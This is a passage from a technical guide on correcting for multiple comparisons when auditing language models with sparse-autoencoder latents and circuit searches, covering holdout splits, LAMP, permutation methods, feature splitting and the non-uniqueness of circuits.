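Webb's holdout method avoids counting the pool:

1. Split the prompts at random into an exploratory half and a holdout half.
2. Search the exploratory half by any method, and choose a few patterns.
3. Test only those patterns on the holdout half, and correct for their number.

The holdout half doesn't influence which patterns are shortlisted, so a pattern shortlisted by luck would pass only through a second, independent coincidence. If the prompts are independent draws from the same source, the FWER is at most α no matter how the search worked. The auditor can use any test, and can control the FDR instead. But the guarantee no longer holds if the auditor looks at the result, changes a setting and tests again on the same holdout half.

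Holdout leaves a smaller sample for both stages. In the earlier example, a latent that is more active on failures by three standard errors had about a 4 per cent chance of passing a Bonferroni correction. On half the prompts, the expected difference is only 2.1 standard errors. With a shortlist of 20, the latent has roughly an 11 per cent chance of making the list and then an 18 per cent chance of passing at 0.05/20, which is 2 per cent overall. Holdout can therefore be worse than Bonferroni for single latents. It becomes valuable when the pool is so large that a real pattern has no chance of passing a Bonferroni correction, or when the search is too complicated for anyone to say what the pool is.

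Hämäläinen and Webb add that the result depends on the split, since a rare pattern may occur in only one half. Hanhijärvi, Puolamäki and Garriga (2009), in *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Pattern Discovery*, point out that some data can't be split at all. For example, someone looking for frequent subgraphs in a single network can't easily cut it into two independent parts. A circuit is also a subgraph of a network, but in a search for circuits the prompts are the random sample, and they are easy to split.

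Some circuit researchers already use separate examples to find and evaluate circuits. For the Greater-Than task, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) used 500 examples to find circuits and another 500 to evaluate them. The second set was used to measure faithfulness, not to test a hypothesis, but it still guards against circuits that fit only the quirks of the first set. Because both sets came from the same template, the evaluation can't reveal whether a circuit depends on that template.

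### Candidates that could never pass

A Bonferroni correction counts some latents that cannot become false discoveries. *Redesigning pattern mining algorithms for supercomputers* (Yoshizoe, Terada and Tsuda, 2015) explains how to leave them out, using an argument by the statistician Tarone.

The strongest result possible for a latent that is active on k of the 300 prompts is that all k are failures. Fisher's exact test then gives a p-value of C(61,k)/C(300,k). For k = 1 this is 61/300, or about 0.2, and each further prompt multiplies it by a little less than a fifth:

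| Prompts on which the latent is active (k) | Smallest possible p-value | 0.05 divided by that p-value, rounded down |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.04 × 10⁻⁴ | 164 |
| 6 | 5.77 × 10⁻⁵ | 867 |
| 7 | 1.08 × 10⁻⁵ | 4,634 |
| 8 | 1.99 × 10⁻⁶ | 25,146 |

The Bonferroni cut-off for 24,576 latents is 2.03 × 10⁻⁶. A latent's smallest possible p-value first falls below this when the latent is active on k = 8 prompts. A latent active on seven or fewer cannot pass, so it cannot be a false discovery. Pattern miners call such a latent untestable, and the auditor doesn't need to count it in the correction.

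Leaving out the untestable latents makes the divisor smaller and raises the cut-off. But a higher cut-off may make some of the excluded latents testable, and those must then be included in the divisor. LAMP, the limitless-arity multiple testing procedure, finds the cut-off for which the divisor is the number of latents testable at that cut-off.

This is easy to do by hand for single latents. Latents with k active prompts are testable if the number of latents active on k or more prompts is no greater than the value for k in the table's last column. Suppose 3,000 latents are active on at least seven prompts and 3,400 on at least six. Latents with seven active prompts are testable because 3,000 is less than 4,634, but those with six are not, because 3,400 is more than 867. LAMP therefore divides by 3,000 instead of 24,576, which raises the cut-off to 1.67 × 10⁻⁵, about eight times the Bonferroni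 one. More common latents can benefit too. For example, a latent active on 12 prompts, ten of them failures, has a p-value of 3.0 × 10⁻⁶, which fails the Bonferroni correction but passes LAMP's.

LAMP keeps the FWER at or below α, as Bonferroni does, because the latents it leaves out add nothing to the risk of a false positive. This guarantee also relies on the fact that the number of active prompts doesn't depend on which prompts failed. An auditor who instead dropped the latents whose activity barely differed between failures and successes would repeat STUCCO's mistake.

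The saving is far larger for combinations of latents. Adding a latent to a set can never increase the number of prompts on which the whole set is active. So if a set is too rare to be testable, every larger set that contains it is also too rare, and the algorithm can skip them all. LAMP also counts sets that are active on exactly the same prompts only once, because they have the same p-value.

LAMP takes a lot of computation because it must find every set that is frequent enough. Yoshizoe and colleagues spread this search over 1,200 processor cores, and on a problem with 11,914 items and 697 rows it ran up to 1,175 times as fast as on one core. An SAE could be harder to search than genetic data of that size if many of its latents are active on most prompts, because sets of such latents stay frequent even as more latents are added.

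### How small the smallest p-value gets by chance

LAMP still treats every testable pattern as a separate risk, so, like Bonferroni, it is too strict for correlated latents. Westfall and Young's permutation method takes the correlations into account. A search makes a false discovery only if the smallest p-value among the null patterns is at or below the cut-off, so the auditor needs to know how small that p-value gets by chance:

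1. Shuffle the failure labels among the prompts.
2. Recompute the p-value of every latent, and record the smallest.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Choose a cut-off that no more than 50 of the 1,000 recorded values reach.

If all 24,576 latents were identical, the cut-off would be about 0.05. If they were independent, it would be close to Bonferroni's, or somewhat higher because Fisher's p-values are discrete. The cut-off for real latents is somewhere in between, and the shuffles give it without a model of how the latents are correlated.

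The method controls the FWER when no latent is related to failure. Usually some latents are, and the method then also needs a condition called subset pivotality, which means that the p-values of the unrelated latents have the same joint distribution whether or not the other latents are related to failure.

Shuffling the labels takes little compute for single latents, because the activations don't change and the model doesn't have to run again. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's table of activations takes up about 28 megabytes, and they tested every latent in under 30 seconds on a laptop. At that speed, 1,000 shuffles would take about eight hours, and a program written for the purpose would be much faster. An auditor with a few hundred prompts and one SAE therefore has little reason to use Bonferroni instead.

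For itemsets, however, Llinares López, Sugiyama and colleagues (2015) found in *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* that reliable results require 1,000 to 10,000 shuffles. An earlier program, FastWY, avoided repeating the search for each shuffle by storing every occurrence of each frequent pattern, but on many data sets this required more memory than a server with 512 gigabytes could provide.

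Llinares López and colleagues' algorithm, Westfall–Young light, needs neither the repeated searches nor the storage. With 1,000 shuffles and α = 0.05, only the 50 smallest of the recorded p-values affect the cut-off. The algorithm can therefore ignore any pattern too rare to produce one of those 50, and it raises the required frequency as it runs. It was up to three orders of magnitude faster on real data. They also tightened the testability bound for very common patterns. In a two-sided test, a latent active on 295 of 300 prompts is as uninformative as one active on five.

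### Treating the search as a black box

Westfall and Young's method needs a p-value for every pattern in the space, but many algorithms never score most of them. Hanhijärvi and colleagues found a correction that works for any algorithm that takes in data and returns patterns with scores. The auditor runs the algorithm on the real data and on n null data sets. For each pattern from the real data, the auditor calculates the share of patterns in each run that score at least as high. The pattern's p-value is the average of these shares over all n + 1 runs.

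The auditor then corrects only for the m patterns that the algorithm returned from the real data. Hanhijärvi and colleagues use Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Holm's method controls the FWER, as Bonferroni does, and never makes fewer discoveries than Bonferroni.

This avoids the mistake Webb warned against because the null patterns are also selected by a search, so the p-value already allows for the advantage that searching gives. Suppose the algorithm always returns ten patterns. Ten times a pattern's p-value is then the average number of patterns per run on null data that score at least as high. The probability of finding one or more such patterns can't exceed that average, so dividing by ten is enough.

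Their experiments show how many patterns an algorithm can find in null data. On a data set of university courses, a search for association rules (rules such as "rows with A tend to have B") returned 51,118 rules from the real table and about 379 from randomised ones. On a retail data set, it returned 4,148 and about 2,704, so a large number of rules was weak evidence of real structure. When Hanhijärvi and colleagues searched the same retail data for frequent itemsets, with swap randomisation as the null model, they found more itemsets in the randomised tables (about 1,615) than in the real one (1,384).

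The guarantee depends on a condition called the minP-property. For any level t, the probability that m times the smallest p-value in null data is at or below t must be no greater than t. This always holds if the algorithm returns a fixed number of patterns, such as a top ten, but it can fail if the number varies and is related to the scores. In one constructed example, the probability at t = 0.6 was 0.644. An auditor can check the property on the null runs, and it held to a good approximation in all the reported experiments.

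If the search returns a single circuit, m is 1, and the p-value becomes (1 + count)/(n + 1), where the count is the number of null runs whose circuit scores at least as well. Méloux and colleagues used this Monte Carlo formula for random networks. An auditor can therefore correct for a choice among 2³²⁴⁹¹ subgraphs with as few as 19 null runs, if each run repeats the entire search with the same settings. A small p-value would mean that the circuit scores better than those the search usually finds on null data, but not that every edge in the circuit belongs there.

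*DeepCOMBI*, a method for finding DNA variants related to a trait, applies the same principle to a search through a neural network. It uses an explanation of the network's predictions to select k variants, then tests only those, on the same data. Reusing the data this way would normally be invalid, but DeepCOMBI repeats its complete workflow on many data sets with shuffled traits and takes its cut-off from the smallest p-values they produce, so the cut-off accounts for both the selection and the test.

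### Replacing repetitions with a bound

A slow search cannot practically be repeated 1,000 times. *Efficient Discovery of Significant Patterns with Few-Shot Resampling* (Pellegrina and Vandin, 2024) replaces most of the repetitions with a mathematical bound. The method measures each pattern's quality. For a latent, this is the share of prompts on which the latent is active and the model fails, minus the share expected if activation and failure were unrelated. The algorithm, FSR, creates c new data sets by redrawing every prompt's label, and records the highest quality in each.

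Westfall and Young's method needs the top 5 per cent of these maxima, and it takes many repetitions to estimate a tail. FSR needs only their average, d, to which it adds a margin. When the auditor treats the number of failures as fixed, the cut-off is:

ε = d + √(2ω ln(4/α)/N) + √(ln(4/α)/(2cN))

N is the number of prompts, and ω is at most μ(1 − μ), where μ is the share of failures. The first square root accounts for how far the real data's maximum may exceed its average, and the second for the error in estimating that average from only c data sets. If the auditor reports only patterns with a quality of at least ε, the FWER is at most α.

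With 300 prompts, the margins are too wide. For 61 failures and c = 10, they are 0.069 and 0.027, or 0.096 in total, as long as some latent is active on at least 61 prompts. A latent that is active on eight failures and nothing else has a quality of only 0.021. To reach 0.096, it would have to be active on at least 37 failures and no successes, even before adding d. The margins are proportional to 1/√N, so with 300,000 prompts and the same failure rate they would total about 0.003.

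FSR is therefore suited to large data sets and slow searches, and Pellegrina and Vandin tested it on tables with up to 11 million rows. They also give a version for data in which the number of failures is random, as it is when an auditor runs some prompts to see what happens, whereas permutation methods keep that number fixed.

### Activation strengths and tokens

Fisher's test uses only whether a latent is active, not how strongly it activates. If the auditor instead uses a t-test on activation strengths, there is no smallest possible p-value, so Tarone's argument doesn't apply.

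The lower limit on the p-value also applies to a permutation test on the difference in average activity, because SAE latents are exactly zero on most prompts. Suppose a latent is active on k prompts and the auditor is looking for latents that are more active on failures. The difference is largest when all k prompts are failures, however strong the activations are, and a shuffle produces that arrangement with probability C(61,k)/C(300,k). The p-value can't be smaller than this, so the table above still holds. Raw neurons differ because in many models they are rarely exactly zero. For them, the auditor can put the test statistics on a common scale and use Westfall and Young's method, recording the largest statistic in each shuffle instead of the smallest p-value.

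Dependence between tokens is more dangerous, because it can make very weak evidence look highly significant. Suppose the auditor treats each token as a separate observation, so that 300 prompts of 20 tokens give 6,000 rows, 1,220 of them from failures. A latent that is active only on one failed prompt, but on every token of it, then has a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴, far below the Bonferroni cut-off for 24,576 latents. Yet the only evidence is that one prompt was a failure, which would be true of a randomly chosen prompt with probability 0.2.

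The auditor should therefore reduce each prompt to one value per latent, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi did by averaging over the last three tokens, and shuffle labels between whole prompts. Whole prompts may not be independent either. If 40 prompts differ only in the names, and the model fails on all 40 for the same reason, they are closer to one observation than to 40. A holdout half drawn from the same batch has the same problem.

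### The cost of repeating a circuit search

LAMP has no obvious counterpart for circuits. It depends on patterns becoming rarer as they grow, but a larger circuit still runs on every prompt. Faithfulness can also rise or fall as edges are added, because some components work against the behaviour. The algorithm therefore can't use a poor circuit to rule out all the larger circuits that contain it.

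Permutation requires repeating the search, which can take too much compute. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), exhaustive patching requires one model run per edge, so 1,000 repetitions on GPT-2 small would take over 32 million runs for each prompt or batch. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which uses patching to locate knowledge inside a model, reports a median of 0.42 GPU-hours for the patching needed to study one edited fact. Repeating that 1,000 times would take 420 GPU-hours, or two and a half weeks on one GPU, while 19 repetitions would take about eight hours. The black-box correction is therefore feasible for a claim about one whole circuit, even when Westfall and Young's method would take too much compute.

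Gradient methods can score all the edges in a few passes through the model, so 1,000 repetitions are realistic. For some claims about edges, the repetitions need no further passes. Suppose the auditor scores each edge by its estimated effect on the logit difference in IOI, keeping the sign, and saves the edge's score on each prompt. Exchanging the right and wrong names for a prompt reverses the sign of the logit difference, and so of every edge's score on that prompt. The auditor can therefore run all 1,000 repetitions on the saved scores, each time reversing the signs for about half the prompts, chosen at random, averaging each edge's scores again, and recording the largest absolute average.

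This gives a Westfall–Young correction over all 32,491 edges, for the null hypothesis that an edge favours the right name no more than the wrong one. It tests the gradient estimate, which can differ from the effect of actually patching the edge. With enough prompts, even an edge with a tiny average effect will pass the test.

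## Telling one discovery from many copies of it

When one pattern passes a correction for multiple tests, others usually pass with it. Suppose latent A is active on 40 of the auditor's 300 prompts, all of them among the 61 failures. An unrelated latent B is active on half of all prompts, so A and B are both active on about 20, all of them failures. Fisher's exact test gives the pair a p-value of 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, far below the cut-off of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a search of all single latents and pairs. Any latent active on at least 14 of A's 40 prompts forms a significant pair with A.

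No correction for multiple tests removes these pairs, because the null hypothesis for each one, that failure is unrelated to whether both latents are active, is false. The mistake is to take the pair as evidence that B matters. Hämäläinen and Webb describe a medical version in which a group of genes causes a disease. A search will also find many rules that combine the group with coincidental genes, and doctors might then limit preventive care to patients who have one of those combinations.

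### Removing redundant patterns

The simplest remedy in pattern mining deals with exact copies. An itemset is closed if adding any other item would make it less frequent. The textbook chapter *Association Analysis* has an example with five shopping baskets that shows how this works. In the table below, 1 means that the basket contains the item:

| Basket | Beer | Diapers | Bread | Milk | Cola | Eggs |
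|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every basket with beer also has diapers, so {beer} is not closed, but {beer, diapers} is. These baskets contain 35 different itemsets, of which only 15 are closed. Keeping only closed itemsets doesn't remove near-copies, though. If two latents are active together on 39 prompts, and each is also active on one prompt without the other, then each latent is closed by itself and so is the pair.

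A productive rule has to meet a stronger condition, which is that each part must add predictive power. Hämäläinen and Webb illustrate this with an imaginary database of 1,000 patients:

| Patients | Number | Share with heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 30% |
| Smokers | 300 | 40% |
| People with stress | 500 | 30% |
| Smokers who drink coffee | 240 | 40% |
| Smokers who do sports | 60 | 33% |
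| Smokers with stress | 200 | 50% |

Smokers who drink coffee have significantly more heart disease than everyone else (p ≈ 1 in 10,000), but no more than smokers in general, so adding coffee to the rule is superfluous. To test whether a condition adds anything to a rule, the analyst applies Fisher's exact test only to the patients who meet the rule's other conditions. Among smokers, half of those with stress have heart disease, compared with a fifth of those without (p < 1 in a million). The combination of smoking and stress is therefore productive, even though stress by itself makes no difference and a search of single factors would have dropped it.

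An auditor can do the same with latents by checking whether B is related to failure among the prompts where A is active. In the opening example, those prompts are all failures, so no addition to A can be productive.

Sometimes either of two nested patterns could reasonably be treated as the original. Suppose a model fails on 50 of 100 prompts. Latent P is active on 60 prompts, including all 50 failures, while P and Q are active together on 30 prompts, all failures. Adding Q raises the failure rate from 83 to 100 per cent (p = 4 × 10⁻⁴), while dropping Q covers 20 more failures (p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰). An auditor should keep the pair if the aim is to find a condition under which the model always fails, or P alone if the aim is to account for the failures as a whole.

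Productive rules need an outcome to predict. *Self-sufficient itemsets* (2010), by Webb, covers sets of items that merely tend to occur together, and looks for those whose frequency neither their subsets nor their supersets can explain. Hämäläinen and Webb list three conditions:

- The set must be more frequent than expected however the analyst splits it in two. Being male is associated with prostate cancer, and having a G in one's name is associated with neither. All three together are more common than they would be if being male were independent of the other two. But they are no more common than they would be if the G were independent of the other two, so the set fails.
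- No item may follow automatically from others in the set. In their example, pregnancy implies being female, so {female, pregnant, oedema} adds nothing to {pregnant, oedema}.
- A larger set must not account for the smaller one. If D occurs exactly when A, B and C all do, then {A, D} looks interesting only because it is part of {A, B, C, D}. The test sets aside the rows that contain both B and C. D never occurs in the remaining rows, so {A, D} fails.

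A set of ten latents can be split in two in 511 ways, so checking every split of every set would take too long. Webb and Vreeken's *Efficient Discovery of the Most Interesting Associations* presents an algorithm that makes the search practical by calculating how good any extension of a set could be and skipping those that cannot qualify.

Krimp, a pattern-mining program based on minimum description length, gives patterns short codes. It keeps a pattern only if its code shortens the description of the whole table, counting the space needed to define the code. Suppose A and B are active together on 40 prompts and C is active alone on another 40. With one code per latent, the table contains 120 codes of log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits each, for a total of 190 bits. If {A, B} gets its own code, the table needs only 80 codes of one bit each. That saves 110 bits, and defining the new code takes only a few.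 Once {A, B} has a code, adding a near-copy that covers the same prompts saves almost nothing, so Krimp leaves it out.

Krimp gives short lists, but it does not calculate a p-value or control an error rate. An auditor who uses it still has to run it on null data to see how many patterns it finds. Hämäläinen and Webb describe a way to combine short lists with significance testing. The method uses swap randomisation to find the most significant itemset, then requires all further random tables to reproduce that itemset's frequency, at least approximately. Patterns that this itemset explains are then no longer surprising, and the process repeats until nothing significant is left.

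### How one concept becomes several latents

SAEs produce families of related latents even when the auditor tests each latent separately. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines feature splitting as a larger SAE dividing a smaller SAE's broad latent into several more specific latents that hardly overlap. For example, a latent for Asian countries might split into separate latents for India, Japan and other countries.

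In feature absorption, the general latent remains but fails to activate in some cases it should cover. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of India and Asia. India implies Asia, so the SAE can activate fewer latents by learning one for India and another for "Asia except India". The second looks like an Asia latent on most texts but unexpectedly fails to activate on those about India.

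The training objective encourages this. Following Chanin and colleagues, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) considers a general feature with direction w₁ and a specific one with direction w₂, where the specific feature occurs only together with the general one. The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. When both features are present, the activation is w₁ + w₂. An SAE with one latent for each feature needs both latents at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2. An SAE with a latent that points along w₁ + w₂ can rebuild the activation with that latent alone at strength √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good, so training favours the second SAE, whose general latent is inactive when both features are present.

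Researchers usually measure absorption on the task of identifying a word's first letter, because they know the right answer for every word. They train a probe for each letter, find the latents that best detect that letter, and look for words where the probe succeeds but those latents are inactive. They count such a word as absorbed if another latent is active on it and points in a similar direction to the probe. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a related test for splitting, which checks whether adding another latent to the best detector raises its F₁ score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) by more than 0.03.

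*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports mean absorption rates of up to about 0.35 in a broad sweep of dictionaries, with higher rates in larger and sparser ones. The rates depend on the spelling task and on the probe, which may not match the units the model uses, but they are high enough that an auditor shouldn't assume a latent covers its whole concept. Using a larger dictionary may not help. Karvonen and colleagues found that larger ones generally gave better reconstructions and more interpretable latents, but could isolate concepts less well unless the SAE's design was hierarchical.

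Before merging copies, an auditor has to decide what counts as a copy. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compare three measures: whether two latents have similar directions, whether they are active on the same text, and whether removing them changes the output in similar ways. They prove that the first two measures can disagree completely, even if both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. Two latents with the same direction may never be active together, and two that are always active together may have perpendicular directions.

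Splitting can make one discovery look like several. Suvorikova and colleagues measure the overlap between two latents' activations h and h′ as E[hh′]/√(E[h²]E[h′²]), which ranges from 0 to 1, where E is the average over texts. Suppose a broad latent splits into four parts, each with a quarter of its energy, meaning its average squared activation. Each part then has an overlap of √(1/4), or 0.5, with the broad latent and zero with the other parts. An auditor who merges latents only when their overlap exceeds 0.9 will count five discoveries, although the four parts together do exactly what the broad latent does.

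They therefore match whole dictionaries instead of pairs. Their method distributes each latent's energy among the latents of another SAE so that the total dissimilarity, weighted by energy, is as small as possible. In an idealised split, the broad latent's energy goes to its parts in the right proportions. In an idealised case of absorption, the share that goes to the specific latent approaches the share it absorbed. These results hold when the related latents are considered alone, but in a full dictionary, other latents can also receive some of the energy.

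### What copies do to the false discovery rate

Suppose an auditor reports 20 latents, of which 18 are near-copies of one real pattern and two are false. The share of false discoveries is 2/20, or 10 per cent. If the auditor merges the copies, one real finding and two false ones remain, and the share rises to 2/3, or 67 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the first is a share of latents and the second is a share of findings, which is probably what a reader of the report wants to know.

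The copies also make it easier for false latents to get onto the list. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the usual way of controlling the FDR, compares the k-th smallest of m p-values with kα/m, so the cut-off loosens as more latents pass. With 18 copies of a strong pattern among 24,576 latents and α = 0.05, the cut-off for the next latent is 19 × 0.05/24,576, or about 3.9 × 10⁻⁵. On average, nearly one unrelated latent will pass that by chance. If the SAE had represented the pattern with a single latent, the cut-off for the next one would be 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, and only 0.1 unrelated latents would pass on average.

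False discoveries can have copies too. If a latent is more active on this set of failures by chance, all its near-copies are too, much as false alarms in the dead salmon came in clumps of neighbouring voxels. The FDR is an average over many hypothetical sets of prompts, but the auditor has only the list from one set. With many copies, a 5 per cent average can come from lists that are usually almost entirely sound but occasionally almost entirely false.

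Merging after the test doesn't fix this, because the procedure's guarantee applies to the longer list. It is safer to first group latents by how often they are active together, without looking at which prompts failed, and then test each group once, so that m becomes the number of groups. Shuffling the failure labels doesn't change the groups, so the permutation tests described earlier remain valid.

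### Testing groups of latents

Grouping latents also recovers real patterns that are hidden when an SAE splits a concept into several latents. Suppose a concept occurs in 16 prompts and the model fails on all of them. A single latent for the concept would have a p-value of 1.5 × 10⁻¹² and pass easily. If the SAE splits the concept into four latents, each active on a different four of the 16 prompts, none can have a p-value below 0.0016, and a search of single latents will miss them all. The auditor can instead test whether failure is related to at least one of the four being active. At least one is active on the same 16 prompts, so the p-value is again 1.5 × 10⁻¹².

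A group that is too broad dilutes the signal. If the group also contains latents that are active on 60 other prompts, 12 of them failures, it is active on 76 prompts with 28 failures, and its p-value rises to around 10⁻⁴, which is too high to pass a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 groups. A significant result shows only that something in the group is related to failure. Further tests are needed to find which members matter, and near-copies may be impossible to separate because each explains the other's association equally well. In that case, the auditor might do best to report the group as one finding and list its members.

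Suvorikova and colleagues derive confidence intervals for how much of one group's energy corresponds to a given group in another SAE. An audit addresses a different question, but two of their conditions apply equally to it. The analyst must choose the groups before seeing the evaluation data, or choose them using separate data, and must sample whole documents rather than tokens.

### Many explanations of one small network

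A circuit search returns one subgraph, so duplicates are harder to notice. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for duplicates in networks small enough to check every possibility. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

The researchers ran every possible subgraph by itself and found 85 that computed XOR without errors. For each one, they listed all the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR, keeping only those that matched the neurons' actual values. Each circuit had 536 interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that, when intervened on, behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including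 some for each algorithm.

Some of these explanations may be copies in the pattern miner's sense, because adding a useless edge to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit, and Méloux and colleagues counted every circuit that worked. However, most of the explanations are incompatible, because they attribute different algorithms to the network or place the same algorithm in different neurons.

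When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network. No network had exactly one interpretation. Preferring the simplest did not settle which interpretation to accept, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

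However, networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. A language model learns far more tasks, so it might also have fewer explanations for each than a toy network does. Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model to check, but they can run the same search several times and compare the results.

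### The Many Circuits study

Makou and colleagues compared 75 circuits for copying a token. They divided tokens into four bands by how often they occur in the training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each of five models, they ran ACDC three times in each condition, with new prompts every time. Circuits for rare tokens were larger in every model but the smallest, and circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than circuits from different bands.

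But repeating the search within one band changed the circuit almost as much as switching bands did. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5 per cent of their combined edges, compared with 36.6 per cent for two from different bands. Between 87 and 93 per cent of the edges specific to one band appeared in only one of the three runs.

Makou and colleagues then tested what the band-specific edges did by adding those from one band to the edges found in all five conditions and measuring accuracy on every band. The average improvement on the other conditions was 81 to 97 per cent as large as on the edges' own, whereas edges specialised for rare tokens, for example, should have helped mainly with rare tokens. Adding the same number of random edges improved accuracy by only one to three percentage points, so the band-specific edges were doing something useful,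 but they did much the same thing in every condition.

The shared core that recovered at least 99 per cent of performance in the four larger models consists of edges found in at least three of the five conditions. Edges found in all five did much worse, keeping only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. The search apparently finds different interchangeable routes in different conditions, so keeping only the edges common to all five removes parts of the mechanism that the circuit needs in some form.

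The measured accuracy of a circuit also depended heavily on how the researchers ran it. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections that the search selected. The more common source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection, including many that the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges found in all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12 per cent at edge level and 97 per cent at source level. An auditor who used source-level evaluation would have concluded that this small core was an almost complete circuit.

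A study that finds no difference needs to show that its method could have detected one. Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to either copy a token from earlier or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of them ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the memorised table on MLP layers. The same procedure clearly separated the two rules in all six. Circuits for different rules shared only 21 per cent of their edges, against 79 per cent for repeated runs on the same rule, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The test can therefore detect mechanisms this distinct, though it might miss a subtler division of labour inside a large pretrained model.

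The band-specific edges still helped their own band slightly more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in all five models. Makou and colleagues attribute it to their ablation method, because it disappeared when they replaced activations with zero and was not significant when they used averages. Both checks are weak evidence, so a slight specialisation remains possible. Replacing activations with zero reduced the three largest models to near chance, which left little difference to find. With averages, the gap in those models was larger than before, at about five to seven points, but too noisy to be significant.

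The broad result also held on a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject. The circuits for different bands again had different edges, and the edges specific to one band again helped the other bands nearly as much as their own. Rare words did not consistently have larger circuits on this task, so that pattern seems limited to copying.

### Whether several valid circuits are a false discovery

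Whether a second valid circuit makes the first one false depends on what the auditor claimed. If the claim was that this subgraph reproduces the behaviour, and a second subgraph also does, both are true discoveries. If the claim was that this subgraph is the mechanism, the second one refutes it or at least leaves it unsupported. If the auditor found different circuits for two kinds of input and claimed that the model handles them differently, that claim can be false even though each circuit is valid. Showing that every edge is necessary within one circuit doesn't establish that the circuit is unique, because another circuit may reproduce the behaviour without those edges.

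Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why circuits may vary. The search may be unstable, several minimal subgraphs may be equally good, or the model may have several independent pathways. Their results support the first two explanations and limit the third. When they removed a circuit from the model, accuracy on the copying task fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to less than 0.5% for the others. The rest of the model therefore contained no other complete pathway, and the alternative circuits must all rely on some of the same edges. This test would not detect a backup that works only together with part of the removed circuit.

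Méloux and colleagues ask whether uniqueness matters. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. An explanation of a network might likewise be good enough if it predicts the behaviour and lets people change it. On this view, an auditor deciding which edges to remove to stop a model from copying can use any circuit that passes the test.

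An audit that relies on what a circuit lacks is harder to defend. Suppose an auditor finds a faithful circuit for loan decisions, sees that no part of it carries the applicant's nationality, and reports that the model ignores nationality. Another equally faithful circuit might include a component that carries this information. The first circuit would still be a true discovery about how the decisions can be reproduced. But the auditor's conclusion requires every faithful circuit to leave nationality out, and one search returns only one of them.

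## Controlling the share of false features in a list

An auditor who reports that a model ignores nationality needs that one claim to be right. But often an auditor only needs a list of latents worth a closer look, and can accept that some will lead nowhere. If the next step is to ablate every latent on the list, each false one wastes an experiment, so it makes sense to control the FDR. If the auditor will publish a finding without further checks, one false discovery is enough to mislead people, so it is better to control the FWER.

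The choice between controlling the FWER and the FDR also matters when people later pick from the list. As Hemerik (2026) explains in *Multiple Testing*, a method that controls the FWER at α makes no false discoveries with probability at least 1 − α. If the full list has no false discoveries, neither does any selection from it, so the guarantee carries over. The FDR guarantee doesn't carry over, because the false discoveries may be concentrated in the selection. For example, if an auditor reports 100 latents at an FDR of 10 per cent and ten are false, a regulator who quotes only the five whose labels mention deception could be quoting five false ones.

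Neither error rate covers the latents missing from the list. Hemerik stresses that failing to reject a null hypothesis means making no claim, so an auditor who finds no latent related to a dangerous behaviour hasn't shown that the model has none.

### Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg on ten p-values

Suppose the auditor tests ten latents at a level of 0.1. The table sorts their p-values and gives the cut-off for each rank under four procedures:

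| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0100 | 0.01 | 0.0034 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.0111 | 0.02 | 0.0068 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.03 | 0.0102 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.0143 | 0.04 | 0.0137 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.05 | 0.0171 |
| 6 | 0.058 | 0.010 | 0.0200 | 0.06 | 0.0205 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.0250 | 0.07 | 0.0239 |
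| 8 | 0.45 | 0.010 | 0.0333 | 0.08 | 0.0273 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.010 | 0.0500 | 0.09 | 0.0307 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.1000 | 0.10 | 0.0341 |
| Discoveries | | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.1/10, so only the first two latents pass.

Holm's method, described earlier, divides α only by the number of latents that remain after each discovery. The third p-value, 0.012, is too large for Bonferroni but is below Holm's cut-off of 0.1/8. The fourth exceeds its cut-off of 0.1/7, so the auditor stops with three discoveries.

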